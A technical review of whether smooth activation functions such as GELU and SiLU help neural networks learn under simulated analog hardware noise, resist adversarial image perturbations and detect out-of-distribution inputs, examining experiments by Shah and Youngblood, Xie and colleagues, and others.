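# Smooth activation functions, adversarial robustness and out-of-distribution detection: what the experiments show

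## What smoothness means and what is being claimed

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of learned weights, then passes each result through a fixed scalar function called the activation function. Without activation functions, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. ReLU (rectified linear unit) was the usual choice for years. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many newer networks use GELU or SiLU, which follow nearly the same curve but round off ReLU's corner at zero.

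The corner matters because training uses derivatives. Engineers who simulated analog computing hardware, where signals are noisy and have few distinguishable levels, found that GELU and SiLU networks learned at noise levels that kept ReLU networks at chance accuracy. They attributed this to the continuity of the derivative. At the end of their paper, they suggested that the same continuity might also help with adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs deliberately altered to cause an error, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the recognition of inputs that come from a different source than the training data.

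They tested neither idea, so the suggestion is a conjecture, and any evidence for it has to come from other people's experiments. Both versions of the paper cite the same two works alongside it: a method by Liang and colleagues (2021) for detecting adversarial images through adaptive noise reduction, and a survey of OOD detection by Yang and colleagues (2024). Judging by their titles, neither is about activation functions.

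### Six activation functions

These six functions recur in those experiments. Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and α in LeakyReLU is a small positive number such as 0.01.

| Function | Formula | Derivative jump at zero | Lipschitz constant | Largest curvature | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, x) | 1 | 1 | undefined at zero, 0 elsewhere | 0 and above |
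| LeakyReLU | max(αx, x) | 1 − α | 1 | undefined at zero, 0 elsewhere | any number |
| Softplus | ln(1 + eˣ) | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | above 0 |
| SiLU (Swish) | x / (1 + e⁻ˣ) | 0 | about 1.10 | 0.5 | about −0.28 and above |
| GELU | x · Φ(x) | 0 | about 1.13 | about 0.80 | about −0.17 and above |
| tanh | (eˣ − e⁻ˣ) / (eˣ + e⁻ˣ) | 0 | 1 | about 0.77 | between −1 and 1 |

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) derived the same Lipschitz constants and checked them numerically in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*. The curvatures of softplus, GELU and tanh match the bounds that Mu and Klabjan (2026) give in *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*. Their bound of 1/4 for SiLU is too low, because SiLU's second derivative at zero is 1/2.

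Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived GELU from a unit that keeps its input x with probability Φ(x) and otherwise outputs zero. GELU is the average output of that unit, x · Φ(x).

### Five properties

A function is continuous if its output never jumps when its input changes slightly. All six functions are continuous, including ReLU, although ReLU's derivative jumps. The phrase "discontinuous ReLU" is still common. The hardware researchers use it, and *RCR-AF* (2025), a paper that proposes a new activation function, attributes "discontinuous decision boundaries" to ReLU. But the class scores of a ReLU network change continuously as the image changes, and the predicted label flips at a decision boundary in both ReLU and GELU networks.

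In this report, a function is smooth if its first derivative is continuous everywhere, the definition used in *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020). If noise pushes the input of an activation function from −0.1 to 0.1, ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1, while SiLU's rises from about 0.45 to 0.55 and GELU's from about 0.42 to 0.58.

Over that same interval, however, the outputs of ReLU, SiLU and GELU all rise by exactly 0.1, because each function satisfies f(x) − f(−x) = x. Here the smooth functions pass on the disturbance as fully as ReLU does, and only their gradient is steadier. The training algorithm uses that gradient, but the finished network classifies images without it.

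Curvature is the size of the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes. A smooth function can still bend sharply. For softplus with a sharpness setting α, (1/α) · ln(1 + e^(αx)), Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) give the largest curvature as α/4 in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*. The bend is gentle at α = 1, but at α = 100 the largest curvature is 25 and the curve is hard to tell from ReLU, even though its derivative is still continuous. ReLU has no second derivative at its corner, which is why *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) uses an "approximate" curvature for non-smooth functions. Replacing ReLU with standard SiLU both removes the jump in the derivative and introduces low curvature, so the result alone cannot show which change mattered.

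Optimization theorists use another definition, calling a function "Lipschitz smooth" if its slope changes at no more than a fixed rate, which limits its curvature. Mu and Klabjan need this condition to prove that gradient descent converges, and ReLU does not meet it. Their theorem is about training and does not guarantee anything about how the trained network handles altered or unfamiliar inputs.

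The Lipschitz constant of a function f limits how much f can amplify a change in its input. It is the smallest K for which |f(u) − f(v)| ≤ K|u − v| holds for every pair of inputs. Luo and colleagues obtain an upper bound on the constant of a feedforward network by multiplying together the constants of all its activation functions and the spectral norms of all its weight matrices (the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector). ReLU's constant is 1 and GELU's is about 1.13, so replacing ReLU with GELU in ten layers while keeping the same weights raises this bound by a factor of 1.13¹⁰, or about 3.4. The bound is often loose, and training with GELU would produce different weights, but GELU's smoothness does not by construction make a network less sensitive.

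Activation functions also differ in the range of their outputs. Tanh is bounded on both sides. ReLU and softplus have no upper bound but never go below zero. SiLU and GELU give slightly negative outputs for moderately negative inputs and approach zero as the input becomes more negative, so replacing ReLU with GELU also introduces negative outputs. This complicates comparisons, especially for OOD detectors that use a network's last features, where the sign and size of the outputs may matter more than any derivative. ReLU and GELU are nearly equal far from zero. For an input of 3, ReLU returns 3 and GELU returns about 2.996.

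### Noise, attacks and unfamiliar inputs

Random noise does not depend on the model, and researchers usually measure its average effect over many draws. Hendrycks and Gimpel ran an early test of this kind on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained eight-layer networks with GELU, ReLU and ELU (another ReLU variant), then added increasingly strong uniform noise to the test images. GELU did as well as or better than the other two. This test added noise only to the inputs of trained networks, whereas the hardware simulations added it during training.

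An adversarial perturbation does depend on the model, because an attacker searches the neighbourhood of an input for the most damaging change. A linear score shows how far this worst case can be from the average one. Suppose a model adds up d pixel values with weights that all have size c, and each pixel can move up or down by ε. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by about εc√d. An attacker who matches each direction to the sign of its weight moves the score by εcd. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the attacker's effect is about 388 times that of random changes. A model can therefore withstand heavy random noise and still fail under a perturbation too faint to see. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that training a model to minimize the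 average loss often does not make it resistant to adversarial inputs.

An OOD input need not be close to any training example or designed to cause harm. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe such inputs as samples that belong to none of the training categories. The detector should reject them while the classifier still classifies familiar inputs accurately. In their example, a medical system should not assign a known diagnosis to a disease that was absent from its training data.

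OOD detection calls for nearly the opposite behaviour from robustness. Noise and attacks leave the correct label unchanged, so the output should change little, but an OOD input has no correct label, so the detection score must change. A network that reacted weakly to every change in its input might resist attacks well and still give a chest X-ray and a photograph of a cat the same confident label.

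OOD detection also differs from accuracy under distribution shift. A dog-breed classifier is accurate under shift if it still names the right breed when the dog is photographed in fog. If the photograph shows a camel, no breed is correct and the classifier should flag the image. The hardware paper blurs this distinction by referring to out-of-distribution robustness in its discussion and out-of-distribution detection in its conclusion, although evidence for one would not establish the other.

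### Measuring adversarial robustness

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on adversarial examples generated against its own current weights. Mądry and colleagues write it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the loss, x for an input with correct label y, and E for the average over the data. S is the set of allowed perturbations, for instance all those that change each pixel by at most ε. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization is the training.

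Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual method for the inner part. From a current image xₜ it computes

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

The gradient gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, η is the step size, and Π moves any result outside the allowed set back into it. To test whether PGD gets stuck in poor solutions, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that other attacks based only on gradients would not do much better, though they could not rule out rare perturbations that raise the loss much more.

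Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after a stated attack alters them within a stated size limit. Xie and colleagues, for example, measure it on the ImageNet photograph dataset with PGD-200, an attack that takes 200 steps and may change each pixel value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust accuracies measured under different attacks or limits are not comparable.

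A model can also look robust only because the attack missed damaging perturbations nearby. This happens with PGD when the model's gradients carry no useful information, a problem researchers call gradient masking. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, guards against it by combining several attacks, one of which uses no gradients. Yu and colleagues describe AutoAttack as a parameter-free ensemble and use it for all their robustness figures.

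Adversarial training computes gradients both to build the attack and to update the weights, and the steadier derivative of a smooth activation function might improve either step. Smoothness also has a small role in the theory. Mądry and colleagues justify the weight update with Danskin's theorem, which assumes a continuously differentiable loss. ReLU networks violate that assumption, but only at isolated corners that training practically never hits. Better gradients also help an attacker who targets the finished network. A weak attack might fail more often against a ReLU network and make it look more robust than it is, so the strength of the final attack matters in any comparison.

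### Measuring OOD detection

An OOD detector computes a score for each input and accepts the input as familiar if the score is high enough. Two basic scores use only the logits, the outputs f₁, f₂, …, one per class, that a network produces before softmax turns them into probabilities.

Maximum softmax probability is the largest of those probabilities, the maximum over k of e^(fₖ) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ). Detectors use it as a measure of the model's confidence in its answer, and treat high confidence as a sign that the input is familiar. The detector ODIN builds on this score. The energy of an input, in its simplest form, is −ln Σⱼ e^(fⱼ). Detectors reverse its sign so that familiar inputs should again score higher.

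Maximum softmax probability and negative energy can disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a maximum softmax probability of about 0.67, and so do logits of 12, 11 and 10. The negative energy is about 2.4 in the first case and 12.4 in the second. An activation function that shifts all the logits by the same amount could therefore change the negative energy without changing the maximum softmax probability.

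Researchers commonly report two figures for a detector. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, with ties counting half. A value of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. Both figures depend heavily on the choice of OOD dataset. A detector that easily separates animal photographs from handwritten digits may do poorly when the OOD images show closely related species.

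## Training under simulated analog hardware noise

Analog accelerators use physical quantities such as light or electric current to do a neural network's matrix multiplications. A photonic chip, for example, can encode inputs as light intensities and weights as the transmission of tiny modulators. This could be fast and use little energy, but thermal fluctuations, imperfect devices and coarse converters between analog and digital signals introduce errors at every step. The claim about smooth activation functions comes from Shah and Youngblood's *Leveraging Continuously Differentiable Activation for Learning in Analog and Quantized Noisy Environments* (2024). They trained networks on ordinary computers while simulating these errors.

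### The simulated hardware

Shah and Youngblood used the approach of their earlier simulator, *AnalogVNN* (2022), which inserts simple operations between the layers of an ordinary network rather than modeling a particular chip. These operations add Gaussian noise, round each value to one of a small number of levels, and clamp values to the range from −1 to 1 because a laser or detector has a maximum signal. In the convolutional networks, they also applied noise and rounding to the weights and biases.

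Rounding would normally block training because its output is flat except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. AnalogVNN therefore skips the noise and rounding operations when it computes gradients. It still uses the activation function's derivative, evaluated at the noisy input.

Shah and Youngblood express the strength of the noise as an error probability, the chance that noise pushes a value to a different level after rounding:

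error probability = 1 − erf( 1 / (2√2 · σ · (2ᵇ − 1)) )

Here erf is the error function, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and b is the number of bits. Neighbouring levels lie 1/(2ᵇ − 1) apart, and the noise causes an error when it exceeds half that distance. Even at an error probability of 0.8, most of the errors can be small. In a range from −1 to 1, that probability corresponds to a σ of about 0.03 at 6 bits and about 0.66 at 2 bits. The larger value would obscure most signals.

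Shah and Youngblood tested precisions from 2 to 6 bits and error probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. They trained a nine-layer convolutional network (ConvNet), two standard image classifiers (VGG-A and ResNet-18) and a small vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. For the transformer, they assumed a noisy analog sensor connected to a digital computer, so only the input images carried noise.

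To vary the corner gradually, they blended ReLU with GELU:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + i · (GELU(x) − ReLU(x))

An interpolation factor i sets the blend between ReLU (i = 0) and GELU (i = 1). The blend's derivative jumps by 1 − i at zero. A second blend uses SiLU in place of GELU.

### How noise changes the slope

The explanation is that noise can change the sign of inputs near zero. Suppose a ReLU unit has a true input x of 0.05, and the noise has a standard deviation s of 0.1. Without noise, the slope is 1. With noise, the input stays positive in about 69% of draws, where the slope is 1, and turns negative in the other 31%, where the slope is 0. The average slope is therefore Φ(x/s) = Φ(0.5), or about 0.69, which is 0.31 too low.

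GELU's slope is Φ(x) + xφ(x), where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. Averaged over the noise, it becomes

Φ(u) + xφ(u) / (1 + s²)^(3/2), with u = x / √(1 + s²)

At the same point this is about 0.5395, compared with 0.5399 without noise, an error of 0.0004. GELU's slope changes almost linearly over this short interval, so upward and downward errors almost cancel.

The gap between ReLU and GELU is much smaller in a single draw, where errors do not cancel. The typical (root-mean-square) error is about 0.56 for ReLU and 0.08 for GELU, a factor of seven, whereas the errors of the averages differ by a factor of nearly 800.

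Shah and Youngblood found gradient errors about 100 times larger for ReLU than for GELU in a single linear layer with 8-bit values and an error probability of 0.5, where the standard deviation of the noise (σ) is only about 0.003. Their training runs used fewer bits and mostly much stronger noise. In the extreme case of 2 bits and an error probability of 0.8, noise of one standard deviation changes GELU's slope at zero from 0.5 to about 0.96, which makes GELU hardly steadier than ReLU.

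They also argue that averaging over a mini-batch, the group of training examples behind each weight update, cannot solve this problem for ReLU. Near zero, the average slope of both functions tends to 0.5, which is GELU's true slope there, but ReLU's true slope is either 0 or 1.

This argument takes the noiseless ReLU as the standard of correctness. The hardware, however, runs a noisy ReLU, whose average output is

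xΦ(x/s) + sφ(x/s)

The derivative of this expression is exactly Φ(x/s), so for a single noisy unit, the average slope is the correct slope of the function the unit computes on average. That function has no corner, and its first term is GELU with a rescaled input. Noise has therefore already smoothed the ReLU, and the remaining disadvantage is that individual slopes scatter between 0 and 1.

The scatter could still matter in a deep network. Suppose a path passes through eight activation functions, and at each one the noise is weak but much larger than the signal. Each GELU multiplies the gradient by about one half, so about 1/256 of it arrives every time. With ReLU, the whole gradient arrives in one noise draw out of 256 on average, and nothing arrives in the others. The average gradient is about the same, but it varies far more with ReLU. A real network sums over many paths and examples,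 which reduces the difference.

Some hardware designs exploit the smoothing effect of noise. Mou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Enabled Event-Domain Computing for Memristive Neural Hardware*, proposed neurons for memristor arrays, grids of devices that store weights as electrical conductances. Each neuron compares a noisy signal with a reference and outputs 1 if the signal is larger and 0 otherwise. That is a hard step, but Gaussian noise makes the probability of a 1 rise smoothly with the signal v:

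p(v) = ½ · [1 + erf( α(v − θ) / (√2 · σ) )]

In this formula, θ is the threshold, α is the gain and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. When σ is 1.7, the curve stays within 0.01 of a logistic sigmoid. *A Fully Hardware Implemented Accelerator Design in ReRAM Analog Computing without ADCs* (2024) describes an earlier circuit design that also uses hardware noise to emulate sigmoid and softmax functions once a network is trained.

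Mou and colleagues tested their neurons in simulation by training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. In one version, they replaced the derivative in the backward pass with a random gate that passed the gradient unchanged with probability equal to the exact slope and blocked it otherwise. A noisy ReLU affects gradients in much the same way. The network still reached 92.06% accuracy when each image was classified by a vote over 50 noisy passes, compared with 92.87% for a network that used precise values throughout. Random slopes of 0 or 1 therefore do not necessarily prevent learning. However, these runs assumed exact weight updates, and Shah and Youngblood's convolutional networks also had noise on their weights.

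### Accuracy under noise

On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, Shah and Youngblood's ConvNet reached 10.78% with ReLU and 77.57% with GELU. They had earlier measured 86.24% for a precise digital version of the nine-layer network in the AnalogVNN study.

The table combines two of their experiments on this network. One compared ReLU, GELU and several LeakyReLUs, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs. The other varied the interpolation factor and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The interpolation results below are for a learning rate of 0.001.

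| Experiment | Function | Derivative jump | Slope just below zero | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeakyReLU | ReLU | 1 | 0 | 10.78 |
| LeakyReLU | LeakyReLU, α = 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 10.30 |
| LeakyReLU | LeakyReLU, α = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 68.58 |
| LeakyReLU | LeakyReLU, α = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 71.41 |
| LeakyReLU | LeakyReLU, α = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 72.48 |
| LeakyReLU | LeakyReLU, α = 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 69.11 |
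| LeakyReLU | GELU | 0 | 0.5 | 77.57 |
| Interpolation | i = 0 (ReLU) | 1 | 0 | 10.53 |
| Interpolation | i = 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 10.61 |
| Interpolation | i = 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 10.58 |
| Interpolation | i = 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 69.11 |
| Interpolation | i = 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 70.28 |
| Interpolation | i = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 71.71 |
| Interpolation | i = 1 (GELU) | 0 | 0.5 | 71.55 |

As the jump shrinks, accuracy stays at chance, then rises by almost 60 points between neighbouring settings, after which further reductions have little effect. A network at chance has failed to train. Adversarial attacks and noisy test images have a different effect, more like that of noise that lowers a network's accuracy after it has learned its task.

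The learning rate can cause the same failure. At rates of 0.1 and 0.01, every function, including GELU, stayed near 10%. At 0.0001, the networks again began to learn at an interpolation factor of 0.7, but reached only 57% to 60%. ReLU failed at all four rates, so the choice of rate within this range does not explain its failure. Other changes to the training procedure might still let it learn.

Interpolation towards GELU also helped ConvNet, VGG-A and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and the benefit grew with depth. When Shah and Youngblood added convolutional or linear layers, some of the deeper networks learned nothing until the interpolation factor was high enough. Many ReLU networks performed poorly at error probabilities as low as 0.3, and ReLU never did better than GELU or SiLU in their experiments.

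In the vision transformer, the gain from GELU and SiLU was smaller, which Shah and Youngblood attribute to the absence of noise inside the network. They also tried gated versions, which multiply the output of the activation function by a second linear output. Interpolating from the gated ReLU to the gated GELU produced no visible trend in accuracy. Shah and Youngblood suggest that these functions are too complex for interpolation alone to capture their smoothness, but the jump in the gate's activation function still shrank as before.

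### Does the derivative jump explain the failure?

Shah and Youngblood conclude that their interpolation results establish "a definitive causal link" between the derivative jump and noise resilience. The LeakyReLU results make this doubtful. A LeakyReLU with a jump of 0.9 learned, but the blend with a jump of 0.4 did not. If the size of the jump alone decided the outcome, the blend should have learned more easily.

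The two experiments probably used different settings, since GELU reached 77.57% in one and at most 71.55% in the other. Shah and Youngblood give an error probability of 0.8 for the interpolation results but state no noise level or precision for the LeakyReLU results. Weaker noise in the LeakyReLU runs could have let networks tolerate a larger jump. A fair comparison would test both families of functions under identical noise.

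LeakyReLU's accuracy rises by 58 points when α increases from 0.01 to 0.1. This change makes the slope for negative inputs ten times larger but reduces the jump in slope at zero only from 0.99 to 0.9, so the larger slope is the more natural explanation. At α = 0.3 the function still has a sharp corner, yet its accuracy closes about nine tenths of the gap between ReLU and GELU. Smoothness may account for some of the remaining five points. Shah and Youngblood report one accuracy per function, with no spread over repeated runs, so small differences in the table, such as the dip at α = 0.4, may be chance.

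In the AnalogVNN paper, Shah and Youngblood argued that ReLU's zero slope for negative inputs makes training difficult, because noise turns small positive values negative and ReLU then sets them to zero. The slope for negative inputs does not explain everything, though. The blend at i = 0.6 has a slope of 0.3 just below zero, three times that of the LeakyReLU that learned, although its slope falls almost to zero at an input of −0.75. The results would therefore also depend on where the units' inputs lay during training.

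The AnalogVNN experiments included two more functions with continuous derivatives, tanh and the standard form of ELU. Without added noise, both did worse on average than LeakyReLU in the nine-layer network. At high noise levels, GELU and SiLU did much better than all the other functions. This supports choosing GELU and SiLU, but a continuous derivative cannot fully explain their advantage, since tanh and ELU have one too. Shah and Youngblood's explanations also conflict, because they attribute the weakness of tanh and ELU to their nearly constant slope around zero but later recommend functions with a constant slope near zero.

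Another experiment by Shah and Youngblood helps to separate the effect of continuity from that of curvature. They narrowed GELU's bend by using x · Φ(kx), with k as large as 3. As with a sharpened softplus, the derivative stays continuous while the largest curvature grows, in this case from about 0.8 to 2.4. Accuracy declined slightly. With a very large k, noise would again switch the slope between values near 0 and 1, as it does with ReLU. By the slope argument, the width of the bend relative to the noise should therefore be what matters.

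Interpolation also changes the forward output and the backward slope together, so it cannot show which of them makes training succeed. Combining ReLU's output with GELU's slope, and GELU's output with ReLU's slope, would separate the two effects. Mou and colleagues ran half of such a test, without noise, by comparing a ReLU capped at 1 with a smooth sigmoid while using the capped ReLU's derivative in both backward passes. The accuracies were 92.78% and 92.69%, so the smoother output did not help there.

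Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Straight-Through Estimation for Robust Neural Networks on Analog CIM Hardware*, applied a detailed noise model in the forward pass but left it out of the gradient calculation. This improved image classification accuracy by up to 5.3% over standard training with noise. The way a simulator computes gradients can therefore affect the result, apart from any effect of the activation function.

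### ReLU networks in other noise studies

A ReLU network can learn under analog noise. In *Improving Noise Tolerance of Mixed-Signal Neural Networks*, Klachko, Mahmoodi and Strukov (2019) modelled a chip that stores weights in flash memory, and trained a six-layer ReLU network for it in software. They calculated the noise on each unit's input from the currents in the circuit. At a power budget of 1.4 milliwatts, where the noise was strong, the network reached 80.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. At 6 milliwatts it reached 87.1%, within about one point of its accuracy without noise.

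Klachko and colleagues combined several remedies, including noise during training, a higher learning rate and limits on signal ranges. They also used batch normalization, which rescales the values in each layer to a standard mean and spread, and applied it even to the network's final outputs. Shah and Youngblood list clamping as the only normalization in their experiments. Normalization keeps signals from shrinking relative to the noise, so the lack of batch normalization could have contributed to ReLU's failure there. But the two groups simulated different noise, and Klachko and colleagues put none on the weights, so comparing the two studies does not establish the cause.

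Without these remedies, Klachko and colleagues' network still reached 67.7% accuracy at 1.4 milliwatts, although it was trained without noise. That accuracy was far above chance, with ReLU's corner present. Two later studies also emphasize matching the noise in training to the noise in use. *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) found large gains for LeNet-5, VGG-11 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 when the two were the same. *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) found that training at the noise level met in use typically gave the best accuracy.

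Normalization can also repair a trained network. In *Robust Processing-In-Memory Neural Networks via Noise-Aware Normalization*, Tsai, Chang and colleagues (2020) added noise to the weights of ResNet-50, a 50-layer ReLU network trained on ImageNet. At the highest noise level, its accuracy fell to 0.40%. They then recalculated the averages and variances used by batch normalization, without changing the weights or activation functions, and accuracy returned to 74.54%. Their noise had an average above zero, so it mostly enlarged all the weights by a similar proportion. Normalization corrects this easily, and noise that averages zero would be a harder test.

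Other recent experiments suggest that bounded outputs help limit the effect of noise. In *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026) trained small sigmoid networks on handwritten digits and added noise after training. The networks were more accurate when the noise entered before the activation function than after it. A sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so it shrinks any disturbance at its input at least fourfold, and when the input is already large, further changes have almost no effect. This filtering comes from the sigmoid's small Lipschitz constant and bounded output, and GELU has neither property.

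*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues, 2026) studies hardware faults that flip bits in a network's stored parameters. The analysis supports using bounded activations, low precision, sparse connections and few layers. In the experiments, networks built from lookup tables stayed accurate at fault rates where standard networks became very inaccurate. These tables output only 0 or 1, so the functions they compute are far from smooth.

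When noise affects only the inputs of a trained network, the activation function appears to matter little. *Geometric Monomial (GEM)* (2026) introduces another family of smooth activation functions and compares its basic version with ReLU, SiLU and GELU on corrupted inputs. All four were equally robust, within statistical uncertainty, at every corruption level tested.

The advantage of GELU and SiLU has also not yet been shown on a physical chip. Shah and Youngblood's Gaussian noise is a simplification, and the choice of noise model can change the result. Klachko and colleagues found that training with their detailed model worked considerably better than training with simpler noise. Optical hardware also makes these functions hard to implement. In a survey, Destras, Le Beux and Gohring de Magalhães (2024) note that state-of-the-art activation functions have no direct optical implementation,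 and that most designs convert signals between optical and electronic form, which takes time and power. GELU and SiLU add a further difficulty because their outputs, unlike ReLU's, can be negative. Shah and Youngblood pointed out in the AnalogVNN paper that hardware that represents values only by light intensity needs either duplicate circuits or twice the time to process negative values.

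## Smooth adversarial training on ImageNet

Unlike the analog simulations, which added random errors during training, adversarial training adds deliberate ones. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie et al., 2020, revised 2021) provides the strongest evidence that smooth activation functions help here too. Xie and colleagues replaced ReLU with SiLU in a ResNet-50 and trained it adversarially on ImageNet. Robust accuracy rose from 33.0% to 42.3%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose from 68.8% to 69.7%.

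### One step in training, 200 in testing

Every PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so strong attacks take a lot of compute when training runs through more than a million images 100 times. Xie and colleagues therefore trained with PGD-1, the version that needs the least. It starts from a random point within the limit of 4 levels out of 255 and takes a single step of 4 levels. Training this way took about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training.

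They tested the networks with PGD-200, using a step size of one intensity level, and report that 200 steps were enough for the attack to converge. A network that had only learned to resist the one-step attack would do badly on this test.

A one-step attack uses only the gradient at its starting point. Suppose a unit in the network has an input of −0.05, and a small change to the image would make that input positive. ReLU's slope at −0.05 is 0, so the gradient doesn't include the effect the unit would have once it switched on. A softplus with a sharpness of 10 has a slope of about 0.38 at the same input, so its gradient already reflects part of that effect. Only an attack with more than one step can recompute the gradient after the unit has switched on.

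### Smoothing only the gradient

Replacing ReLU with a smooth function changes the network's outputs and the gradients used in the training attack, the weight updates and the final test attack. Any of these changes could explain a rise in robust accuracy.

Xie and colleagues separated some of them by keeping ReLU in every forward pass and changing only the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Wherever the calculation called for ReLU's slope of 0 or 1, they could substitute the slope of softplus with a sharpness of 10:

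slope = 1 / (1 + e^(−10x))

They did this for the attacker alone, for the optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) alone, and for both.

| Slope used by the attacker | Slope used by the optimizer | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | 68.8 | 33.0 |
| Softplus | ReLU | 68.3 | 34.5 |
| ReLU | Softplus | 69.4 | 35.8 |
| Softplus | Softplus | 68.9 | 36.9 |

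All four finished networks are ordinary ReLU networks that differ only in their weights, so the 3.9-point gain from the first row to the last comes from the weights learned in training. It cannot come from negative outputs, a different output range or any other feature of a smooth function in the forward pass. Simply replacing ReLU with a smooth function could not have ruled these out, because the finished network would have used that function in its forward pass.

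Using the softplus slope for the attacker raised the network's robustness by 1.5 points but lowered its ordinary accuracy by half a point. Harder training examples usually have this effect, and the same slope also made one-step attacks on trained ReLU networks stronger. Using the slope for the optimizer helped more, adding 2.8 points of robustness and 0.6 points of ordinary accuracy, and reducing the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59. In ordinary training, without attacks, the same change to the optimizer raised accuracy only from 76.8% to 77.0%.

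Xie and colleagues describe the softplus slope as a better gradient. Strictly speaking, it is less accurate, because ReLU's own slope gives the exact gradient of a ReLU network everywhere except at the corners. The softplus slope gives the gradient of a slightly different function, but it may be more useful because it accounts for units that are close to switching on or off.

The experiment also does not separate two possible explanations. The softplus slope is continuous, but it is also above zero for negative inputs, so units that are switched off still receive updates. In Shah and Youngblood's simulations, LeakyReLU learned well under noise, and its slope is above zero for negative inputs but not continuous. Repeating the backward-pass experiment with LeakyReLU's slope would show whether continuity adds anything here.

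### Replacing the function itself

When Xie and colleagues also used the sharp softplus in the forward pass, robust accuracy rose by another 1.8 points, to 38.7%. The gradient change alone had therefore given about two thirds of this function's total gain of 5.7 points. Standard softplus, GELU, ELU and SiLU all did better than the sharp softplus, and SiLU did best.

The table includes a further function, SmoothReLU, which they designed to rule out one of the alternative explanations.

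| Function | Derivative jump | Largest curvature | Output for negative inputs | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | undefined at zero | 0 | 33.0 |
| Softplus, α = 10 | 0 | 2.5 | slightly positive | 38.7 |
| SmoothReLU | 0 | α, learned in training | 0 | 40.3 |
| SiLU | 0 | 0.5 | slightly negative | 42.3 |

A jump in the derivative cannot explain the 3.6-point gap between the sharp softplus and SiLU, since neither function has one. Curvature alone does not predict the order either. SiLU bends much more gently than the sharp softplus, but standard softplus bends more gently still, with a maximum curvature of 0.25, and it did not match SiLU.

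SmoothReLU addresses the fact that all the other smooth functions respond to negative inputs, while ReLU does not. It is exactly zero for negative inputs, and for positive ones it is

SmoothReLU(x) = x − (1/α) · ln(αx + 1)

with the slope αx / (1 + αx). The slope starts at 0 and climbs towards 1, so it has no jump. The network learns one positive value of α for each layer. With this function, robust accuracy was 7.3 points higher than with ReLU. Since SmoothReLU gives neither an output nor a slope for negative inputs, the gain does not depend on either. This weakens the LeakyReLU explanation for the full swap, although it does not settle what happened in the backward-pass experiment.

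However, SmoothReLU differs from ReLU for positive inputs. With α = 1 and an input of 3, it returns about 1.61 instead of 3. Its slope is below 1 at every input, so each unit shrinks any change in its input. Some of the 7.3 points could come from this damping.

The last comparison directly varies the size of the jump in slope at zero. ELU equals x for positive inputs and α(eˣ − 1) for negative ones. Its slope is α just below zero and 1 just above, so it is smooth only when α = 1. A variant called CELU uses α(e^(x/α) − 1) for negative inputs, which makes the slope 1 on both sides for any α. When Xie and colleagues increased α from 1 to 2, robust accuracy fell by 7.9 points with ELU but by only 0.5 points with CELU.

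Comparing ELU with CELU gives stronger evidence that the jump in slope reduces robustness than comparing ReLU with SiLU, because ELU and CELU have the same output range at any given α. But the comparison doesn't isolate the jump, because ELU's steepest slope and curvature also grow with α. At α = 2, ELU's steepest slope is 2 and CELU's is 1, so ELU has twice the Lipschitz constant and can amplify a perturbation twice as much at each unit. Away from the corner, ELU's largest curvature is 2 and CELU's is 0.5. Values of α below 1 would make a fairer test. At α = 0.5, ELU's slope jumps by 0.5, but its Lipschitz constant is still 1 and its largest curvature away from the corner is only 0.5. If robustness fell there too, the jump would be the likely cause.

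### Attempted remedies and larger networks

If ReLU merely makes the one-step attack too weak, adding a second step should help. Xie and colleagues trained the ReLU network with a two-step attack (PGD-2), which raised robustness by 0.6 points and lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.1 points. Using the slope of softplus to compute the one-step attack had raised robustness by 1.5 points without the extra computation.

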